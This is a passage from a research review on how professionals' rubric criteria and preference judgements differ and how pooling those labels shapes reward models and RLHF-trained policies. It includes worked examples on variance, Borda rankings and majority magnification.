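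In one finance task, the user asks how a bank can keep enough liquidity during a market shock without selling assets in a hurry. Criteria worth 10 points each require the correct formula for the liquidity ratio and at least three numerical warning signs. Another, worth 7 points, requires at least two ways of adjusting the timing of payments. The expert wanted a detailed answer that a bank's treasurer could act on.

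Law and finance rubrics also differ in who the response is for. A non-expert asks the question in 47% of the law tasks but 26% of the finance tasks. *PLAWBENCH*, a separate legal benchmark with 850 questions, similarly combines advice to the public with case analysis and document drafting. A lawyer writing criteria for a reply to a worried tenant may want disclaimers and plain next steps, but might find both a nuisance in a reply to a colleague. Differences between the average law rubric and the average finance rubric would therefore partly reflect who is asking, not just what each profession values.

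*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 80 tasks created by 38 annotators and divided equally among physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The tasks resemble work the annotators might give a junior colleague, and a good response usually takes several pages. Annotators spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and wrote a justification for every criterion. Across the four fields, 62.9% of the criteria concerned reasoning, 34.1% concerned extracting information and 3.0% concerned style.

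Most of the reasoning criteria check whether the logic and conclusions are correct, so the 62.9% is stronger evidence of a preference for correctness than for critical analysis. One criterion requires a chemistry answer to arrive at a pH of about 9.05, and another requires an investment memo to state that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments. A response could meet both without examining any assumptions.

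HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic health conversations, uses physicians' criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that these include factual accuracy, following instructions and telling people when they need further care. The dietitians and psychologists likewise preferred responses that refer people to a professional. This preference may be common to the health professions, though the legal rubrics similarly address the limits of what a response can safely advise.

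The number of criteria per task averages about 10 in HealthBench, 15 in PLAWBENCH, 17 for finance and 18 for law in PRBench, and 31 in ProfBench. A report of several pages needs more criteria than a reply to a patient's question, and each project gave its experts different instructions, so these averages don't mean that a consultant wants three times as much from a response as a physician does.

### Giving a judge the criteria

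Expert criteria may help an LLM judge more than an expert persona does. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade responses to 101 tasks, one criterion at a time. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.589 between the two experts and 0.603 between OpenAI's o4-mini and the experts. GPT-4.1 did as well as o4-mini.

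*ProfBench* reports less favourable results. On 1,127 judgments, human graders agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a similar measure for more than two graders) of 0.912. Wang and colleagues scored the LLM judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising criteria that a response meets and those it misses. The best judge scored 79.2 out of 100. Even with explicit criteria, it made mistakes that the human graders would probably rarely make, given how closely they agreed.

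These newer judges were tested in different fields from those of the dietitians and psychologists, and they had an easier task. GPT-4 had to determine what mattered as well as which response was better, while a judge with a rubric only checks whether a response contains items that an expert has already marked as important. Strong agreement on individual criteria therefore doesn't show that, without a rubric, the judge would choose the same response as the expert.

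### Why frequent criteria may not decide a choice

How often a criterion appears in rubrics doesn't show how much weight practitioners give it when choosing between two responses. As in the weighted-sum model of choice, a criterion that both responses meet has no effect. If a rubric has ten accuracy criteria worth 8 points each and one tone criterion worth 3, and both responses are fully accurate, tone alone decides which gets the higher total, even though accuracy matters far more to the expert.

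The rules for writing rubrics also affect the counts. Akyürek and colleagues told experts to put only one requirement in each criterion, so a correct legal analysis may need ten criteria while a kind tone needs one. They also wanted criteria that most readers would mark the same way, which favours facts and figures over qualities such as warmth. Style's 3% share in *ProfBench* could partly reflect how hard it is to turn style into a yes-or-no question.

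Rubrics are an especially poor test of whether practitioners value comprehensiveness. Akyürek and colleagues told experts that the criteria together should cover every aspect of a perfect response, and the instructions for *ProfBench* were similar. A rubric written this way rewards coverage whether or not its writer would choose the more comprehensive of two responses. But it may not reward length much. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write less, its responses were 31% shorter than at the normal setting, but its score fell only from 65.2 to 62.2.

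The points are a better measure than the counts of how much each priority matters to experts, but like the education specialists' ratings, they don't force experts to choose between priorities. Professions may also use the scale differently. The lawyers in *PRBench* used the highest and lowest points more often than the finance professionals did, which could mean that legal requirements are more absolute or only that lawyers are more willing to give extreme scores.

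To check whether stated weights match actual choices, researchers need the same people to score responses and choose between them. *JudgmentBench* provides both for 30 legal tasks, with 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices from practising attorneys, who judged the same items both ways. Researchers could record which criteria each response met, fit a weighted sum of the criteria to the attorneys' choices, and compare the fitted weights with the points in the rubrics. Since most criteria belong to a single task, the criteria would have to be grouped into categories such as legal accuracy and practical utility. If a category earned many points but hardly affected the choices, a reward model trained on the rubrics would give it more weight than one trained on the attorneys' preference pairs.

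## How much do members of one profession agree with each other?

Members of one profession often disagree about which response is better, and much of that disagreement seems to come from taste or professional outlook rather than carelessness. A separate reward model for each profession would still average over those differences. It would help only if profession explained a good part of the disagreement among all the annotators, and no published study seems to have measured how much it does.

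### Splitting the disagreement in two

Suppose each person has their own weight on explanation. The variance of these weights, meaning their average squared distance from the overall average, splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Say educators put an average weight of 0.8 on explanation and programmers 0.2, the groups are equally large, and the standard deviation inside each is 0.6. The overall average is 0.5 and each group's average lies 0.3 from it, so the variance between groups is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance within groups is 0.6² = 0.36. Profession therefore explains

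0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 20%

In this invented example, the two averages are one standard deviation apart, which most researchers would call a large difference. Even so, if the weights follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer will care more about explanation than a randomly chosen educator about 24% of the time. Predicting each person's weight from their profession's average instead of the overall average would reduce the typical error only from 0.67 to 0.60.

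In practice, researchers estimate each person's weight from a limited number of choices, and the estimation error adds to the variance within groups. This makes profession look less important than it is. If half of the 0.36 variance within groups were estimation error, profession would explain 0.09 / 0.27, or a third, of the real differences. The share that profession explains therefore depends on how much colleagues disagree because they want different things and how much because individual choices are noisy.

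### Teachers and psychiatrists rating the same responses

Scholz, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Partnering with AI*, asked eight computer science teachers at German secondary schools to rate a language model's feedback on student code. The researchers made up the student requests, which were about recursion (when a function calls itself). For each request, the teachers first said what feedback they would give, then saw the model's feedback and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their own idea of good teaching. The teachers' average ratings ranged from 3.20 to 4.61.

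That range may exaggerate the disagreement, because the two teachers each rated a different set of 20 responses and the more generous one had advised on the system's design. A better test is to compare teachers who saw the same responses. Scholz and colleagues sorted the ratings into negative, neutral and positive and calculated a disagreement score for each of three groups of teachers. The scores were 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50, which appear to mean that two teachers in the same group put the same response in different categories 40% to 50% of the time.

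Teachers split over how specific a hint should be. One thought it helpful to reveal a missing calculation, while another in the same group did not. Two teachers in another group disagreed about whether the term "stack overflow" was too advanced for students. Factual mistakes can't explain much of this disagreement, since the teachers rated 55 of the 60 responses as correct and the other five as partly correct. Some teachers may have had different classrooms in mind, which could make them disagree even if their tastes were identical. One said he would answer a certain question only if the class had already discussed the topic.

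Other professions are divided too. Education specialists in the Delphi study disagreed about emotional support, and software engineers about comments in code. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp disagreement among three psychiatrists, even after they spent 90 minutes calibrating their ratings together. Each psychiatrist then rated 360 responses to invented mental-health prompts on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses, was 0.27 overall and between 0.09 and 0.30 for individual factors. All of these are below 0.40, a common minimum for agreement.

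The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a response was clear enough about the AI's limits. Of the 170 responses that psychiatrist A scored 4 out of 5 on this factor, psychiatrist C scored 163 a 2. Interviews showed that they had different standards and that neither had overlooked anything. C gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

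These figures probably overstate how often the psychiatrists would disagree about preference pairs. Jafari and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation that counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. C gave 92% of responses a 2 on this factor, but a strict marker and a lenient one can still agree on which of two responses is better. The researchers also picked the three psychiatrists for their different specialities and approaches, so three picked at random might agree more.

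Agreement also depends on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed closely on how soothing emotional-support responses were (weighted kappa of 0.80) but much less on how endorsing the responses were (0.40).

### What divides ordinary annotators

The broadest evidence on why people disagree comes from a study that did not group annotators by profession. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and its annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, so the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the scores. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.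 By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were divided.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories within four classes. A pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
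| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Four causes, such as whether or how to refuse | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length and detail were the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and errors played a part in only a minority of divided pairs. The percentages are rough, because the researchers had to guess the causes from the text and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa was just under 0.6). The annotators were a general pool, and they differed over both length and technical complexity. Teachers and programmers might well differ over these too, but it isn't possible to tell from the data how much the annotators' jobs contributed to their disagreements.

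Reward models were bad at recognising pairs of responses that divided annotators. Ideally, a reward model would give both responses similar scores when people are split. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores gave an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, and 1.34 points on pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify these strongly divided pairs. The AUC for ordinary reward models was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing (0.5), even when training included every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

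An LLM judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. A developer who trains a policy on such scores will push it towards one side of a dispute about as hard as towards a response that everybody prefers.

### Stable habits and estimated reliability

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that at least some individual habits persist. If people's tastes instead changed at random from day to day, averaging would remove most of the disagreement. In the study, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. The researchers turned each label and explanation into an embedding, subtracted the part that reflected the sentences being judged, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier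 was right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

The classifier probably relied partly on writing style, since some annotators wrote longer explanations or used words such as "may" more often. That doesn't imply that they would choose different responses. But the annotators also used the labels differently, and one chose "neutral" more often than the others. The task is very different from comparing chat responses, so the result mainly shows that personal habits can be real but barely visible in a single judgement. A study of professions therefore needs many judgements from each person to separate taste from noise.

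Some training methods assume that a person who regularly dissents is unreliable. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has one true preference, and give each annotator k a reliability η_k, the probability that their label matches it. Let p be the probability, according to the model being trained, that the annotator's chosen response is truly the better one. The probability that the label is correct is then

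w = p · η_k / (p · η_k + (1 − p) · (1 − η_k))

Training gives the label weight w for the chosen response and 1 − w for the rejected one. The annotator's reliability then moves towards the average w of their labels, and the cycle repeats. Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 picks a response that the model gives only a 5% chance of being better. Then w is about 0.32, so about two-thirds of the label's weight goes to the response they rejected. If this happens often, their reliability falls and their later labels count for even less.

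Cao and colleagues estimated the reliability of 227 MultiPref annotators. Whatever starting value they used, most estimates were close to 1, but some were much lower. Their method also raised the length-adjusted win rate of a model based on Llama 3 from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge.

RE-PO seems to catch real mistakes. In one example from another dataset, the prompt asked only for a category number, and the response labeled better gave the number followed by a long series of unrelated problems. RE-PO gave that label a 3.7% chance of being correct. But a low reliability score doesn't prove that an annotator is careless. If four-fifths of the annotators were programmers, an educator who consistently wanted more explanation could get a low score for being in the minority. The benchmark can't rule this out, because it measures how well the model suits one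 judge. The researchers also checked that RE-PO recovers known reliabilities, but that check can't rule it out either, because they created the unreliable annotators by adding noise to the labels.

### Is a dissenting expert wrong?

When an expert disagrees with the majority, developers can't tell from the vote alone whether the expert made a mistake or has a good reason to want a different response. They should correct or discount a mistake, but discounting a legitimate preference makes the model worse for everyone who shares it.

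Asking people to judge the same pairs again shows whether their disagreements with each other are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" choices to test models.

Repeat judgements also provide a benchmark for agreement between people. Someone with an 80% chance of choosing response A each time will make the same choice twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The dietitians studied by Szymanski and colleagues agreed with each other on 75% of overall choices, and they might not have repeated their own choices much more often than that.

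Researchers could use this to measure how much profession matters. Suppose that, on the same pairs, a person's two judgements agree 80% of the time, two members of one profession agree 72% of the time, and members of two different professions agree 70% of the time. The eight-point drop reflects stable differences between colleagues, and the further two-point drop reflects profession. For two equally large professions, the share of stable differences that profession explains is

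drop between professions / (drop between professions + 2 × drop within a profession) = 2 / (2 + 16) ≈ 11%

This assumes that people don't simply remember their first answers, which would make them look too consistent.

A stable choice can still be mistaken. A teacher who can't see a bug may choose the broken program every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people may also interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. In that case, developers should ask a clearer question before considering separate reward models.

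Asking dissenters for their reasons helps to distinguish these cases, particularly when someone can check the reasons against facts. Running a fix can settle a programmer's objection that it will crash, but not a teacher's objection that it gives away the exercise. The psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers is closer to the teacher's objection. Reasons are imperfect evidence because people can invent them afterwards, and some relevant facts can't be known at the time of rating, such as how a reply will affect a patient months later.

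### What is lost when datasets delete divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues could study HelpSteer2's divided pairs only because they had the individual annotations, because the original public release left out samples with high disagreement. Such filtering can greatly obscure differences between professions, as a small example shows.

Suppose two educators and two programmers judge every pair of responses. On some pairs, all four have an 80% chance of choosing A. On others, each educator has an 80% chance of choosing A and each programmer an 80% chance of choosing B. Deleting every pair with a two–two split would remove about 15% of the pairs on which the professions agree and 51% of those on which they differ. The professions would then look more alike than they are. A reward model tested only on the remaining pairs would also look more accurate than it would be on the full range of requests.

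Removing inconsistent annotators, rather than the pairs that divide annotators, can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded highly inconsistent annotators from data on harmful content, the majority's verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators' ratings therefore leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out, though the new verdicts weren't necessarily better. Developers can leave doubtful labels out of a training run and still publish them, along with each annotator's anonymous identifier, profession and any reasons they gave.

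## Can one reward model represent groups that want different things?

One reward model can represent groups that want different things if each prompt reveals which group is asking. Otherwise it can learn only a blend of the groups' preferences, and policy training then favours the majority's preferences even more. The blend also may not favour the responses that would benefit people most on average. How much this matters depends on how often the groups rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

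### One pair, two professions

Take the failing function again, with response A giving a hint and response B supplying the fix. Suppose educators choose the hint with probability 0.80, programmers choose it with probability 0.25, and 30% of the labels come from educators. These numbers are made up. In the pooled labels, the hint wins with probability

0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.415

and the reward gap that matches this is

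r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.415 / 0.585) = −0.343

The reward model would have learned a gap of +1.39 if trained only on educators' choices, and −1.10 if trained only on programmers'. The pooled gap is close to zero, the same as if every annotator had a 41.5% chance of choosing the hint.

A pooled reward model ranks the fix first every time, so it predicts 58.5% of choices correctly. A reward model that also received the chooser's profession would predict the hint for educators and the fix for programmers, and would be right 76.5% of the time. If the model has to infer the profession from the prompt, and the prompt points to the right one 90% of the time, the figure is

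0.9 × 76.5% + 0.1 × 23.5% = 71.2%

where 23.5% is how often the model would be right if it always confused the two professions.

| What the reward model can use | Educators' choices predicted | Programmers' choices predicted | All choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the chooser | 20% | 75% | 58.5% |
| A prompt that signals the profession correctly 90% of the time | 74% | 70% | 71.2% |
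| The chooser's profession | 80% | 75% | 76.5% |

Pooling hurts only educators on this pair. Programmers do slightly worse with the 90% signal than with no signal, because the model sometimes misclassifies them as educators. If prompts indicated the right profession less than about 66% of the time, the signal wouldn't help anyone, because the reward model would still be most accurate if it ranked the fix first for everybody.

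This pair divides the professions far more than a typical pair does. Knowing the profession improves the prediction here by 0.135 nats, about 75 times the average improvement in the votes from Scale AI's application. Pairs like this one are probably uncommon in everyday use, though the test on those votes could have missed some differences in taste.

### What the prompt has to reveal

A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, and training only compares responses to the same prompt. One network can therefore learn to reward hints when a prompt comes from a teacher and fixes when it comes from a working programmer, as long as it is trained on enough labelled examples of both.

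A prompt can give strong clues to the user's profession without containing a job title, such as a mention of their Year 10 class or an error log from a company's server. A stated purpose, such as marking, may be a better guide than profession to what the user wants.

In the calculation above, the prompt signals the profession of the person who *chose* between the responses. When people vote on answers to their own questions, that person is also the one asking, but paid annotators often judge prompts that other people wrote. If programmers label prompts that begin "I teach an introductory course", the reward model will learn what programmers think teachers want. So a single reward model is enough when the prompt reveals who is asking and the people labelling such prompts share the asker's preferences, or at least know them well.

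When two people send the same prompt but want different answers, a single score per response will be wrong for at least one of them. A larger network won't fix this, and more labels will only make the estimate of 0.415 more precise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, in which developers need one policy for a mixed population because they can't observe a user's type. It adds that a single policy may be preferable anyway where a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

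### How policy training magnifies the majority

The reward gap of −0.343 is small, but policy training can greatly magnify its effect, because the exact solution raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that writes the hint and the fix equally often,

odds of A against B = e^(−0.343 / 0.1) = (0.415 / 0.585)^10 ≈ 0.032

The trained policy writes the hint about 3% of the time, although 41.5% of the labels favoured it.

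*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power, 1/β, is between 10 and 100. Even a power of 10 turns an 80–20 split into 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

Who gets hired to label therefore strongly affects what the policy writes, even when nobody's preferences change. With educators supplying 30% of the labels, the policy writes the hint 3% of the time. If they supplied 45%, it would write the hint about half the time, and at 60%, 96% of the time.

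Using majority votes as labels makes the policy even more extreme. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects reduce several people's labels to a majority vote before training. If three annotators from the 30–70 mix judge each pair and the majority's choice becomes the label, the hint's share of the labels falls from 41.5% to 37.4%. The policy then writes the hint only 0.6% of the time.

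Annotators who understand this could try to exploit it. If educators always chose the hint, even when they slightly preferred the fix, the hint's share of the labels would rise to 47.5% and the policy would write it 27% of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training gives annotators an incentive to misreport in this way. Real annotators might not bother, since they would have to care about the resulting model and know how others choose.

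The reference policy that training starts from can also shut out a preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which a very lopsided reference policy leads training to discard a minority view. If the reference policy writes hints only 1% of the time and 80% of people prefer them, training with β at 1 raises the share of responses with hints to only about 4%. A smaller β would let the reward raise it further, but no reward can make the model write a response that the reference policy never writes. The paper also reports collapse in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

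Magnifying the majority preference is useful when disagreement comes from mistakes. If 20% of annotators choose a broken program because they missed the bug, the policy shouldn't write broken programs 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, where raters disagreed 37% of the time and much of the variation may be random. But training magnifies an 80–20 split just as strongly when it comes from professions with different needs.

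### Win rates and average benefit

A developer might accept that educators lose out if the policy does the most good overall, but pooled training doesn't guarantee that. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who introduced the term "hidden context", proved that pooled training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator chooses a response over a random alternative.

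The proof is short. When the Bradley-Terry scores fit the pooled choices as well as possible, every response y satisfies

average over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z)

where z is a randomly drawn alternative. The right side is y's actual win rate. The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly drawn pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

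A win rate leaves out how much each person gains or loses. Suppose 60% of people value response B at 1.0 and response A at 0.8, while the other 40% value A at 1.0 and B at 0. If each person chooses the response they value more, B wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But the average values are

A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.88
B: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

The majority would have been almost as happy with A, but B is useless to the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income customers. These customers would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, even though the few who need the grant lose a lot by not hearing about it.

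The example depends on people always choosing the response they value more. If the majority see little difference between A and B, they may choose somewhat inconsistently, and then the strength of their preference affects the win rate. They would have to choose B more than about 83% of the time for B to win, since 0.6 × 0.83 is roughly 0.5. If they chose B 70% of the time, A would win.

Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to learn the average value instead. If the same 60–40 vote came from a majority who value A at only 0.2 and a minority who value B at 0.9, the averages would be 0.52 for A and 0.96 for B, so B would be better. Nobody could distinguish this population from the previous one by its votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the right order from such data, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to people who choose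 inconsistently.

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps, even without their profession. Suppose each annotator judges two pairs like the hint and the fix. If everyone had a 41.5% chance of choosing the hint, 17.2% would choose it both times. With the mix of educators and programmers, the figure is

0.3 × 0.80² + 0.7 × 0.25² = 23.6%

The excess shows that the annotators' preferences differ, which single labels can't show. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels this way to estimate how much preferences vary.

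With three or more responses, pooling preferences can favour one that few people really want. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium-length ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average value, but the medium-length summary ranks first because it wins comparisons with either, though only 50.3% of the time. It wins because users who strongly favour one extreme still prefer medium length to the opposite extreme.

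The ranking also depends on which responses annotators compare. Shirali and colleagues give a case in which raising a third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. When they estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center opinion survey questions, changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking of the answers in 20% of cases and the top answer in 9%. Something similar could happen when training on preferences between chatbot responses. If most candidate responses to coding prompts are versions of the fix, a hint's win rate will mainly reflect how often it beats them.

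The Borda result has exceptions. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that other loss functions lead to other voting rules. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Xiao and colleagues showing that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. Neither result makes the outcome match average benefit, because majority votes also don't measure how much people care.

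Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition under which pooling does rank responses by average value. Each person's departure from the average must be independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response. Random misjudgments might come close to meeting this condition, but differences between professions don't, because an educator who values one hint more than average will tend to value other hints more too.

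*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss of average benefit as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that training delivers. Halpern and colleagues summarise the results in terms of η, which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. When η is large and each annotator makes one comparison, this ratio is at least about η/2 for every method. For RLHF without a KL penalty, it is at least about η and may grow as fast as η². These are worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical mix of professions would lose.

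### The impossibility result behind MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short for some groups. They assume that each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are weighted sums of features of limited size, that the data are unlimited, and that developers train the policy with a KL penalty. They also assume that the features vary independently enough for different weights to produce different scores. The result applies to a group only if it differs from some second group by more than any other group does.

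Under these assumptions, the group gets less from the pooled policy than from a policy trained on its own reward. The theorem gives a minimum for this loss, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the labels shrinks.

The first step of the proof is easy to see in the running example. With two groups, the distance between a group's choices and the pooled choices is the distance between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the labels:

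educators: 0.7 × (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.385
programmers: 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.165

Because the features have limited size, choice probabilities can differ only if the weights differ. The pooled weights are therefore wrong for both groups, and more wrong for educators. The rest of the proof shows that a policy trained on the wrong weights scores lower on a group's own reward than a policy trained on the right ones.

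The theorem proves less than the word "impossibility" may suggest. It rules out giving every group its ideal policy through one pooled reward, but the guaranteed loss could be very small. It doesn't guarantee any loss for a profession whose preferences lie between those of two others. The proof also assumes that the pooled reward model matches the mixture of choices exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove that one Bradley-Terry model generally can't do this, because it requires the gaps between three or more responses to add up, and the gaps implied by blended choices usually don't. This makes the size of the bound less trustworthy than the reason for it.

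The same conflict arises for any single policy that can't distinguish the groups, however developers train it. Chakraborty and colleagues' method also produces a single policy, but with a different compromise that prioritizes the worst-off group.

An experiment with annotators simulated by GPT-4 illustrated the effect. When two groups with opposing preferences were equally large, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of two to one, it predicted 73% of the larger group's choices and 49% of the smaller group's. At ten to one, it predicted 42% of the smaller group's choices, so most of the drop in accuracy for that group had already occurred at two to one. Real professions presumably disagree less neatly than groups that GPT-4 simulates from contrasting instructions.

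### Where pooling costs little

However, people in different professions want many of the same things. Suppose educators choose a correct response over one with an obvious error 90% of the time, and programmers do so 95% of the time. With the same 30–70 mix, a pooled reward model ranks the correct response first and predicts 93.5% of choices. Knowing the profession wouldn't improve its accuracy, because both groups rank the responses in the same order. Policy training would then magnify a preference that both groups share.

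Pooling can also work when only one group cares about a quality. If educators choose the response with an explanation 80% of the time and programmers have no preference, that response is preferred in 59% of the pooled labels. With β at 0.1 and a starting policy that includes an explanation half the time, the trained policy includes one 97% of the time. This suits educators and is no worse for programmers.

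Theory partly supports this reply. If everyone prefers one response to another, and each person's preferences are consistent, the preferred response does at least as well against every alternative. It therefore has the higher win rate, and a reward model that can give each response any score will rank it above the other. But real reward models score all responses with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of features can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons can be wrong for that pair. Later work extended the result to some richer models, but the result shows only that such failures can occur, not that they are common.

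An experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues shows that pooling labels from different groups can lose a minority's preference even when it is compatible with the majority's. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on film reviews with simulated labels. 80% of the labels came from simulated annotators who preferred positive reviews of any length, and 20% from annotators who preferred short reviews, whether positive or not. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, but the trained model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

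Shirali and colleagues found that pooling did less harm, even with conflicting preferences. They relabelled HH-RLHF to simulate equal numbers of people who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on the pooled labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the average of the three rewards, compared with 93.9% for one trained on labels that all three types agreed on. Responses with very different average rewards are easy to order, so overall agreement can be high even when pooling fails on the closer pairs.

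The same thing can happen when the groups are professions. Imagine a dataset in which 90% of pairs resemble the one with the obvious error and 10% resemble the hint and the fix. A pooled reward model would correctly predict 90.0% of all choices, and a model given the profession would predict 91.8%. A developer could reasonably decide that 1.8 points weren't worth the effort, but the pooled model would still be wrong about 80% of educators' choices on the divided pairs. To discover this, the developer would have to test the reward model separately on those pairs, with labels from each profession.

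## What happens when reward models are trained on one field or on several?

Training a large reward model on several fields seems to help it recognise correct answers, although the measured gains are small. Among very small models, separate models for each field have done better. Neither result shows how well a model trained on several fields fits the preferences of each profession, because the tests use predetermined correct answers rather than practitioners' choices between responses. Researchers have tried domain-specific reward models since at least *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), but a more recent dataset with separate pools of annotators allows a closer comparison.

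### Four pools of annotators

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 samples that succeeds NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked in four pools. The general pool had no special entry requirement. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators needed to be fluent in the language of their tasks.

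All four pools received the same ranking priorities. Overall helpfulness came first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, and annotators could use length or complexity to break a tie. The code pool also had to check whether the code had enough comments and followed an established coding style. The multilingual pool had to penalise responses in the wrong language.

The code pool judged different kinds of prompts from the other pools, whose annotators had to skip anything that required writing or understanding non-trivial code. The dataset therefore can't show whether a programmer and a chemist would disagree about the same response. Every pool also had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset leaves out the questions on which clinicians and lawyers would have the most to contribute.

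Agreement between annotators was very high after Wang and colleagues filtered out the largest disagreements. Weighted kappa was 0.896 for general tasks, 0.894 for STEM, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for multilingual tasks. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people judged each sample, scoring the two responses from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The researchers kept the three judgments closest to one another and dropped the sample if even those were more than two points apart.

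Suppose five programmers answer −3, −2, 2, 3 and 3. The first two judgments are discarded, the other three average 2.67, and the sample enters the dataset as "response 2 is much better". Two of the five preferred response 1, but the sample would count as a near-consensus in the published agreement figure. A kappa of 0.897 is therefore compatible with the sharp disagreements about style that other researchers have found among software engineers.

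### The reasons annotators wrote down

Each annotator also justified their choice in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues searched these notes for words associated with five themes. The table shows the share of notes containing at least one such word.

| Theme | General | STEM | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 41.9% |
| Coherence and format | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 39.1% |
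| Length and detail | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 21.7% |
| Helpfulness | 17.2% | 17.7% | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| Complexity | 8.6% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 6.0% |

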